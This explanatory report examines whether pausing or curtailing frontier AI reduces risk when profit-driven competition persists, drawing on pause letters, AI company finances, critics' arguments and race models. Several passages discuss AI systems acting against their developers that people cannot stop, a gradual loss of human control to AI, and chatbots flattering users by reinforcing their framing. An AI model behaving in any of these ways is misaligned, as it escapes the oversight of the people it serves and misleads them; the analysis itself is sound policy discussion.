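# Can pausing or curtailing AI reduce risk if the economic system that drives it stays the same?

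## What would a pause restrict, and what drives AI development now?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train their most capable models by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips, often for months, and sell access to the models. Proposals to pause or curtail AI would stop, cap or slow that work so that safety research, law and public debate can catch up. These proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors.

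Some critics argue that no such restriction can reduce risk while the economic system that drives AI stays the same (the futility argument). Their opponents trust sector-specific governance, meaning rules for one industry or technology that leave the general rules of ownership and markets as they are. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what the proposals would stop and how strong the commercial pressure against them is.

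### Pause, curtailment and pacing

A pause is a halt to training or releasing AI models above some level of capability, either for a set time or until conditions are met. The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked that the halt be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter drew 31,810 signatures. The labs did not pause, and their current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

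The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not call for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. A pause of this kind would block a company's next product but not its existing business, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 throughout.

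A curtailment is a lasting limit on how much AI companies build, how capable it may become or where people may use it. A lasting moratorium on new data centres would be one example. The same institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence proposes a more ambitious limit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures.

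The 2025 statement, published in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is one sentence long. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Because the ban could end if these conditions were met, it could fairly be called a very long pause, but it belongs with the curtailments because it has no end date and nobody can say when, or whether, the conditions will be met. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, likewise contrasted a global ban with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The statement sets no threshold for what counts as superintelligence. The 2023 letter used a specific model as its yardstick, but a government enforcing the 2025 statement would first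 have to decide how to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it.

Pacing means slowing improvements in AI capabilities without stopping development. People in the AI industry called for it in 2026, most prominently Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time, while training continues, to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it.

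### Which risks a limit on training would touch

Four worries recur in these documents, though not every signatory shares all of them. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them. Another is misuse, such as for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many signatories also fear the concentration of power in a few companies or governments, and the fourth worry is job loss. The 2023 letter raised both the automation of "all the jobs" and the loss of control of civilisation, and the 2025 release listed concerns ranging from economic displacement to human extinction.

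A limit on training addresses some of these risks much better than others. It is most effective against loss of control, because that danger grows with capability and comes mostly from systems that do not exist yet. It only partly addresses misuse, since it prevents new dangerous abilities but does nothing about the models that criminals can already use. Its effect on jobs is weaker still in the short run, because employers have not finished putting existing models to work and could go on doing so for years under a complete freeze on new ones.

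It is unclear whether a cap on AI capability would increase or reduce concentration of power. It would let weaker developers catch up with the leaders, who could not advance past the cap. But it would also protect the leaders from any newcomer with a better model, and they would keep their customers and cash.

The signatories of the 2023 open letter seem to have understood this. They asked for a six-month pause, which would not save anyone's job, but they also asked for new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, and well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

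### What "economic system" means

In this report, "the economic system" means private ownership of firms, production for profit, competition between firms, and finance from investors who expect a return. A much broader definition would make the dispute impossible to resolve. A law requiring a licence to train large models would leave this system in place. Taking the AI companies into public ownership would change it for one industry, and abolishing outside shareholders would change it for all of them. The definition excludes rivalry between states, because governments also want AI for military reasons and might still want it under any system of ownership.

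People with very different views of the AI industry agree that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but they disagree about what policies should follow from this. Amodei, who runs one of the companies, writes that commercial incentives can increase the risks by spurring a race to the bottom. West (2026), a critic of the industry, also used the phrase "race to the bottom" in testimony to the US Senate in June, and warned that the public would bear the losses through higher prices, lost jobs and economic instability.

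### The size of the commercial drive

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The total is as much as $740 billion. Not all of this is for AI. *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) notes that the companies do not consistently disclose the AI share, although their executives say that AI demand drives most of the spending on data centres and servers.

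In January, analysts expected these four companies and Oracle to make about $485 billion in capital investments this year. By July, they expected about $730 billion. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports an estimate of $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure investment through 2032. That is about 3.6% of US output a year, a larger share than the railways, the highways or the electric grid took in their booms.

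These sums are forecasts or cover single years, whereas commitments are spending that a company has already signed for. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg count of the combined commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet alone accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that have yet to begin, some of which run for 30 years, and the rest is for orders of equipment, energy and other things. The total is rough because each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money goes to purchases unrelated to data centres, such as content deals.

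Anthropic shows what the same pressure looks like at a company whose whole business is frontier AI. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026 and so had to open its books. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the main figures from its filing of 2 November:

| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
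| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

A year earlier, its quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion. Its net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, far larger than the operating loss. Most of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), which has little to do with how the business performed. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on compute, the computing power it needs to train and run its models. It had bought some on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones.

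That price difference gives the company a strong reason to sign long contracts. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

### How commitments create a need for revenue

At last quarter's rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion in revenue over a year. The payments due under those contracts over the next year alone are slightly more than that, before any other expenses, and the total owed equals about thirteen years of revenue at the same rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it is in no danger of missing next year's payments. But it cannot make the later ones unless its revenue grows, and it signed the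 contracts on the assumption that revenue would keep rising steeply.

The same holds for the companies that build the data centres, and the short life of their equipment makes it worse. Much of their money goes on chips that lose their value after around five years. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that earn money for five years and are then worthless, and its investors want a return of 12% a year. The research firm Gartner uses that rate as the minimum return for this kind of investment. The chips must then bring in about $27.7 billion a year after running costs. If they earn nothing in the first year, they must bring in about $36.9 billion in each of the other four, a third more.

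During a pause on training, chip owners could still use their chips to run existing models for customers. But they would lose the sales growth they expected from better models, and the chips would keep ageing. Competition adds to the pressure. Price cuts that came with new model versions, along with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A company that had to stop improving its models while the price of existing ones kept falling would find its contracts harder to pay for each year.

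Borrowing strengthens these pressures because companies must pay interest on schedule, whereas they can postpone dividends. For years the large technology companies paid for their buildings out of their own cash flow, but they can no longer do so entirely. Of the four, only Microsoft took in more cash from its operations in the third quarter than it spent on capital projects. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, anticipates a shift towards debt and concludes that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations.

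Even without a pause, the revenue seems unlikely to arrive in time. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that Gartner calculates data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue by 2030 to cover their costs and earn that 12%, but forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion. Goldman Sachs also finds AI revenue below the break-even point, but is more hopeful about the eventual return. The Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings think investors will probably lose patience. If they are right, financial markets could slow AI development without a regulator's help, even though companies would fight a pause because they need the revenue.

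Some commitments are less binding than others. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX, which owns large data centres, describes an agreement with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. But either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, and payments over that period would total less than $4 billion at the full rate. A company with many contracts like this could cope with a pause much more easily than one with a 30-year lease.

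### Two claims that are easy to confuse

With this much money at stake, companies and their investors would probably press to have any pause shortened, weakened or lifted. How well this supports a critic's case depends on whether the critic claims that a pause would not reduce the risk at all, or that it would reduce the risk but still leave it too high.

A pause can reduce risk without reducing it enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% without a pause and 7% with one, and that a society is willing to accept 1%. The pause would leave the risk far above the acceptable level, but it would still be a substantial reduction of almost a third.

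The futility argument depends on the claim that a pause achieves nothing, but much of the evidence offered for it supports only the weaker claim that a pause is not enough. Suppose a government bans the training of larger models, then lifts the ban after two years because investors want their money back. That pause was clearly not enough, but whether it achieved nothing depends on what safety researchers and lawmakers did during the two years and how quickly the companies made up for the delay.

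## Why do critics say a pause is futile while the profit motive remains?

Critics of a pause start from the view that the danger lies less in AI itself than in the economy that builds and uses it. Many people share that view, but far fewer conclude from it that a pause would achieve nothing. Some of the best-known writers who share it want a pause or something stronger.

### What the critics conclude

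In 2021, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". In the longer passage that downes.ca's *Ted Chiang* reproduces, he uses unemployment as an example. He says that nothing intrinsic to technology puts people out of work, and that employers lay people off because capitalism pushes them to cut costs. With strong social safety nets, he adds, people could judge a technology on its merits instead of worrying about how corporations will use it against them. This remedy would not replace the economic system.

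In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders build on Chiang's remark. They imagine an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could give one doctor five times the patients and fire the other four. Market incentives, not the software, decide which happens. They therefore object that research pauses, data-centre moratoria and government screening of models "fail to take into account the larger social problems" that govern AI. They add that China's success with models that anyone can download illustrates the "futility" of any pledge to scale back deployment. They would rather steer AI than slow it, and they propose taxing profits, enforcing antitrust law and making companies pay for the energy and environmental damage they cause.

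Schneier and Sanders had been more sympathetic to moratoria in July. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they called opposition to data centres "just a starting point" and backed state regulation of AI and a tax on AI computation. Together, their two essays suggest that moratoria miss the main target and would not be enough, which is a weaker claim than saying they have no effect.

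Michael Albert, a left-wing critic of markets, writes in an August 2026 essay for ZNetwork that a full stop to AI development looks "increasingly necessary" and that he will "gladly advocate" a pause in the meantime. He considers three options: letting development continue, pausing it until an independent body approves a plan, or shutting it down for good. He blames profit-seeking, market competition and, increasingly, chief executives' desire for power, but he doubts that ownership is the whole problem. He thinks nuclear and biological weapons, unlike a hammer, are bad no matter who uses them, and he fears that even well-meant AI would take over the caring, teaching and conversation that make people human.

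*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, a 2025 post by the pseudonymous A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, comes much closer to calling a pause futile. A. Nobody argues that no regulatory framework will stop companies and governments from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that reasons as well as humans in every domain, because if one company keeps its safety limits, another will drop them and win. Yet A. Nobody also calls a worldwide moratorium, enforced by all governments, the "only real solution", and rejects it only because countries would suspect one another of cheating. A. Nobody therefore predicts that nobody will impose a proper pause, but doesn't show that one would fail. The post also cites ChatGPT's inability to find serious flaws in the reasoning as support.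 This is poor evidence because, as one commenter replied, chatbots tend to reinforce whatever frame the user gives them.

The most developed theory comes from Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on risks to civilisation. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, he traces AI disasters, environmental collapse and world war to shared causes, which he calls "generator functions". The main one is rivalry, in which people, companies and countries get ahead at the expense of others, while technology keeps multiplying the damage they can do. If governments deal with one danger at a time, he expects the next to appear before long, so he says that treating a single danger gains only a little time.

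A critic can draw four arguments against a pause from these writers: the pressure returns after the pause, the work moves elsewhere, money corrupts the rules, and the harm comes from how people use AI rather than from training it.

### The pressure returns

1. The prospect of profit makes companies want to build more capable AI.
2. A pause stops the work but leaves that prospect in place.
3. When the pause ends, the companies resume and make up all the ground they lost.
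4. Nothing that happened in the meantime makes the resumed work safer.
5. So the pause changes the date of the danger and nothing else.

Schmachtenberger supports the first two premises by comparing a strong incentive to an ecological niche. If people can make a living from something harmful, somebody eventually will. The AI companies' spending commitments are consistent with this reasoning, since the companies would still have to pay for chips and data centres during a pause.

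The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth premises, which critics rarely defend. These premises also apply mainly to a pause with an end date, like the six months that the 2023 open letter requested. Companies could wait out such a pause, but the open-ended ban on superintelligence proposed in 2025 would stay in place until they got it repealed or proved that its conditions had been met. Anyone who expects them to get it repealed is relying instead on the argument that money corrupts the rules.

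### The work moves elsewhere

1. A powerful technology gives those who use it an advantage over those who refuse it.
2. No government can enforce a limit on the whole world.
3. Companies or countries outside the limit will therefore carry on and pull ahead.
4. So the limit changes who builds dangerous AI, but not whether anyone builds it.

In The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), Schmachtenberger illustrates the first premise with a thought experiment about the plough. Some early cultures might have refused it because they did not want to beat and castrate the animals that pulled it. They would have grown less food, raised fewer children and lost to neighbours who used the plough. He concludes that once a technology gives its users a competitive advantage, their rivals have to adopt it or something comparable.

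The podcast host Jim Rutt pressed Schmachtenberger on whether well-designed rules could prevent this. Rutt proposed a carbon tax that would start at $50 a ton and rise to $200 over fifteen years, with a matching tariff on goods from countries that did not tax carbon. Schmachtenberger answered that Brazil or Russia might keep buying untaxed Chinese goods and grow faster, until voters in the taxed country demanded repeal. The scheme could plausibly fail this way, but that does not refute Rutt's more modest claim that the tariff would be a partial fix that made defection more expensive.

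Very few organisations could take over restricted AI work, because it requires so much computing power. A. Nobody writes that AI development can happen in a basement "with enough computing power", but the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get that power. A government that wanted to find the organisations capable of the work would know roughly where to look.

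Schneier and Sanders are right to raise competition from China as a serious problem, but their own remedies face it too. If Chinese developers would overtake American companies that scaled back, they would also gain on American companies that had to pay higher taxes and the full cost of their energy. Changing the economic system in one country would not help either, since the Soviet Union had no private shareholders and still raced to build nuclear weapons. The risk that AI development would shift to other countries is a good reason to want an international agreement, but a weak reason to wait for the end of capitalism, which would have to happen in every rival country at once.

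### The money corrupts the rules

1. A rule that cuts profits gives companies a reason to weaken it.
2. The companies have more money to spend on weakening it than its defenders have to protect it.
3. The politicians and officials in charge of the rule have careers and ambitions that the companies can help or harm.
4. So the companies will weaken the rule until it no longer reduces the risk.

Schmachtenberger holds that economic power is more fundamental than law. A government can restrain a company only so much, because the company can fund the government's opponents, hire lobbyists or threaten to move its headquarters abroad. He thinks campaign-finance reform won't solve this, because the politicians who would have to pass it were elected under the current system. Rutt added the economist Mancur Olson's point that a small group with a large stake in an issue usually beats a large group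 whose members each have a small stake.

The fights over data centres are a small-scale test, with mixed results. Officials in Saline township, Michigan, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. According to Schneier and Sanders, the developers sued the town of 3,000 people, forced a settlement and went ahead. But Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars. Schneier and Sanders think such campaigns mostly stop speculative projects that might never have gone ahead. If so, the number of blocked projects overstates the opposition's power, though the opposition still has some.

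This argument also counts against changing the economic system. Companies rich enough to make a six-month pause ineffective would fight far harder against a break-up, heavy taxation or public ownership, which would cost them more. A critic who believes that companies can always use their money to defeat regulation has no obvious reason to think that they couldn't also defeat a radical change in ownership.

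The natural answer is that a larger cause would attract a larger movement. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes such a movement already organising around an immediate demand for a moratorium on data centres. By April, legislators had proposed moratoria in at least twelve states, and dozens of cities, towns and counties had enacted them. Maine's legislature also passed one, but the governor vetoed it. On this view, restrictions are one way opponents of the system gain strength, so a critic who wants a different system has a reason to support them.

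### The harm comes from ordinary use

The remaining argument applies even if companies comply with every restriction. Butterick warns in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI working exactly as intended could corrode democracy by further concentrating capital. Albert gives the example of the roughly 400,000 paralegals in the United States. If AI doubled what each could do in an hour, law firms could halve everyone's hours at full pay, or dismiss 200,000 people and use the threat of dismissal to cut the wages of the rest. He expects them to do the second. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) likewise describes AI as a machine for shifting income and power from labour to capital.

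Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of worry from wages to human control of society as a whole. Their case has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
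3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies turn wealth into political power and then into more wealth.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not be able to keep themselves alive.

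The third step, the least familiar, concerns how companies and states depend on people. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies cater to ordinary people because those people have money, mostly earned from employers who need their work. States also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments funded by oil revenue, which can take less notice of their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same, and with automated police it would have less to fear from protest.

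A formal model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) supports part of this argument. When several AIs bid against one another for human cooperation, people receive a larger share. But as the AIs stop depending on people, the value of that cooperation falls to zero and competition no longer helps, however many AIs are bidding. The model does not show that AIs will ever become this independent.

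Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes that each step leads to the next. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that would slow the process, such as political opposition and open social conflict. The campaigns against data centres are an example of such feedback. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that economic, cultural and political pressures would together wear it down, but they give reasons why this could happen, not evidence that it will.

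Critics can use *Gradual Disempowerment* to argue against a pause only if they also assume that existing models are enough to do the damage, which the paper does not claim. That assumption is quite plausible for lost jobs and lower wages, but much less so for the loss of human control over society, because Kulveit and colleagues describe machines that outcompete people at almost everything. A cap on capabilities below that level would block the third step of their argument.

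*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, describes an intermediate stage in which people who work alone compete with people who work with AI assistants. If the AI-assisted workers win on efficiency but their output departs from human values, important work could drift away from those values before AI can do it unaided.

Kulveit and colleagues see some use in restrictions. They propose taxes on AI revenue and restrictions on AI's role, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI ownership of assets. They expect such measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. But they also call these measures potentially important steps towards more robust solutions, and believe that people can still intervene.

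Kulveit and colleagues also see a risk in public ownership. If the state distributes the wealth that AI creates, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The economy then serves people only as long as the state chooses to make it do so, a problem they call shifting the burden.

### Root causes and points of intervention

All four arguments treat the profit motive as the root cause, meaning a condition that produces many harms and will keep producing them if someone stops only one. The point of intervention, where someone can break the chain between a cause and a particular harm, may be somewhere else. Besides a motive, a company needs chips, electricity, engineers and permission to train a frontier model. A government that effectively withholds chips or permission can prevent the training, however much the company wants to go ahead.

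Albert himself mentions a good example, counterfeiting. Few activities are as directly profitable, but governments punish it severely without trying to eliminate the desire to be rich, and most people never try it. The laws don't stop every counterfeiter, but it would be absurd to call them futile.

Albert observes that governments acted against counterfeiting because it threatened banks, the rich and governments themselves. Critics can therefore make a good reply, that a pause on AI would have fewer powerful supporters and would have to survive opposition from some of the richest companies in the world. Even if it survived, the profit motive would keep producing other dangers. This second point follows from Schmachtenberger's theory, and a simple calculation shows when it is convincing.

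Suppose the root cause produces five independent dangers, one of them AI, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any decade. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 64%. If governments eliminate the danger from AI and do nothing else, the chance is still about 55%. In that case, Schmachtenberger would be right that dealing with one danger at a time achieves little.

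Now suppose that AI has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe in each decade and the other four dangers have a 1% chance each. The total risk over a century is again about 64%, but eliminating the danger from AI reduces it to about 33%. That one intervention cuts the total risk almost in half without changing the root cause.

Schmachtenberger could answer that the dangers are not independent, because money and talent shut out of AI would go into something else. Some surely would, but a pause would be futile only if the replacement were about as dangerous as frontier AI, and most other ways to invest several hundred billion dollars are not that dangerous.

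Attention to root causes can also make a pause more attractive. Replacing an economic system would probably take decades, and the companies expect to build far more capable AI sooner than that. Albert wonders whether a pause until there is a safe path might in practice mean a pause until society's institutions have changed fundamentally. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* describes Schmachtenberger as looking for ways to modify existing institutions, such as Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy, rather than waiting for a sudden transformation. He also fears that a government powerful enough to suppress every danger would become a tyranny. That is a real objection to some ways of enforcing a pause, but it doesn't show that a pause can't work.

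### Which premises are empirical

Logic alone shows that a cause can persist while someone blocks one of its effects. Whether this would happen with AI depends on facts. Each argument has at least one premise that evidence could overturn:

| Argument | Premise to test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure returns | Companies recover all the lost ground, and nobody uses the time well | Industries that resumed more safely after a halt, or never fully resumed |
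| The work moves elsewhere | Almost all of the restricted work reappears outside the limit | Rivals that lack the chips to take it over, or an agreement that binds them |
| The money corrupts the rules | Rich industries defeat any rule that costs them enough | Expensive rules that lasted and worked |
| The harm comes from ordinary use | Existing models are enough to cause the harm | Serious harms that only more capable models can cause |

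One clear success is enough to refute a critic who claims that regulation always fails when breaking the rules is profitable, but not one who claims only that a pause on AI will probably fail, because AI could be harder to restrain than the industry in the example. Testing that weaker claim requires comparing AI with many industries, including those where the rules failed.

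## How does competition for profit produce risk, and can a rule change the outcome?

Competition for profit makes a technology dangerous because firms ignore harm that falls on other people and fear losing to a rival who takes less care. Economists have built simple mathematical models of both problems. In most of them, a rule can change what firms do while they still maximise profit.

### Costs that fall on other people

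An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide and profit. Suppose a company expects to earn $5 billion from releasing an AI model that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. If the company is worth $100 billion, its owners cannot lose more than that. Their expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the release looks like a good decision to them. Society's expected loss is $20 billion. Customers would have to gain more than $15 billion from the model to make the release worthwhile for society, and the company has no reason to check whether they do.

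This example has no rival in it. A monopolist would make the same mistake, so reducing competition would not be a complete cure.

### Two firms and a fine

Suppose two firms each choose between a Careful and a Fast way of developing AI. The table uses invented numbers to show what a firm earns, in billions of dollars.

| The firm's own choice | If its rival is Careful | If its rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
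| Careful | 10 | 2 |
| Fast | 16 | 6 |

Both firms earn more if both are Careful (10 each) than if both are Fast (6 each). But each firm earns more by choosing Fast, whatever its rival does: 16 instead of 10 against a Careful rival, and 6 instead of 2 against a Fast one. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both firms choose Fast and earn 6 each.

A government now fines firms that choose Fast. If the fine is F and the probability of detection is p, choosing Fast costs a firm pF on average. Against a Careful rival, Fast then earns 16 − pF, which is less than the 10 Careful would earn once pF exceeds 6. Against a Fast rival, it earns 6 − pF, which is less than the 2 Careful would earn once pF exceeds 4. So when pF is above 6, Careful earns more whichever choice the rival makes. For example, with a fine of 10 and a 70% chance of detection, Fast on average earns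 9 against a Careful rival and loses 1 against a Fast one.

The firms still compete, with the same owners and the same motive. But both now choose Careful, so neither pays the fine and each earns 10 instead of 6. A rule can therefore work while firms seek profit, though whether one would work for AI depends on the actual payoffs.

A weaker rule, with pF between 4 and 6, leaves one firm Fast and the other Careful, because each firm wants to do the opposite of its rival. That might halve the number of ordinary accidents, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe if a single Fast firm could cause one.

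The fine also has a ceiling, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. If a firm has 8 and a court fines it 80, it will go bankrupt after paying 8. The expected fine, pF, can then exceed 6 only if the probability of detection, p, exceeds 75%.

That standard is very hard to meet if the authorities act only after an accident. Suppose Fast development causes an accident 5% of the time. The average penalty is then at most 0.4, and a fine large enough to deter the firm would have to exceed 120, fifteen times what the firm can pay. Inspectors who check a firm's work before release can find violations without waiting for an accident, so they can bring p, the chance of a penalty, much closer to 100%. The economist Joshua Gans argues that liability after the harm works better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios, but the limit on what a firm can pay makes liability poorly suited to the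 very largest harms.

A fine can fail to deter a firm even when detection is certain. If a lone Fast firm earned 20 instead of 16, it would gain 10 by breaking the rule and could lose only 8, so no fine could make Fast development unprofitable. A government would have to withhold chips or permission instead. AI companies that need fast-growing revenue to pay for their computing contracts may be in roughly this position.

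### A race to build the first AI

Real competitors differ in skill, and there may be more than two of them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that includes both complications. It has five main ingredients:

- **Teams.** A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI.
- **Capability.** Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
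- **Safety.** Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **The winner.** The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- **Enmity.** A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

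Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own:

1. All teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n.
2. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
3. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ.
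4. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n.
5. The gain equals the cost when s = μ/(en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams, because each team is then less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. It also rises with enmity, and it falls as skill becomes more important.

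Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, these give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
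| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

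The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. In the top left cell of the table, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins half the time. If an inspector made both choose 0.9, each would still win half the time because their safety levels would still be equal, but the probability of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%.

Enmity between governments would have the same effect as enmity between companies. Anything that made losing less painful, such as an agreement to share the winnings, would make the race safer.

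### Whether a greater danger slows the race

A catastrophe would ruin AI companies along with everyone else, so a large enough danger might lead them to slow down on their own. Recent models differ on whether it would.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger would not slow competing firms. An invented example shows why. Suppose deploying a powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each of two firms loses 300. If all goes well, the first firm to deploy earns 50 and the other earns nothing. Deploying first is worth 80% of 50 minus 20% of 300, or −20, which is a bad bet. But if the rival is going to deploy anyway, waiting is worth −60, so a firm that cannot stop its rival will deploy. Making the catastrophe ten times worse changes the values to −560 and −600, but the gap between them is still 40, because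 the firm faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe whichever firm deploys.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once there are enough firms, they all race even though each expects to lose from reaching artificial general intelligence. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out of the race, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win.

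In their model, extra resources such as computing power always speed up development, but they can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm can then do more safety work. Limiting computing power in such a market could therefore increase the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high enough, restraint is the only outcome in the equilibria they study, even without government intervention.

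The two results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when a firm stops. Tan assumes that the rival goes ahead regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader who pauses stops the danger from growing, and a rival who catches up then has the same reason to pause. Tan's assumption seems closer to the truth for the last step of a race, when one release could decide the outcome. Fudenberg and Koh's seems more realistic for the years before that, when companies can watch and respond to each other.

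*Racing to the Precipice* treats information as dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because the teams in the first model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to one another, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to take fewer precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can use the same knowledge to check that a rival is holding back.

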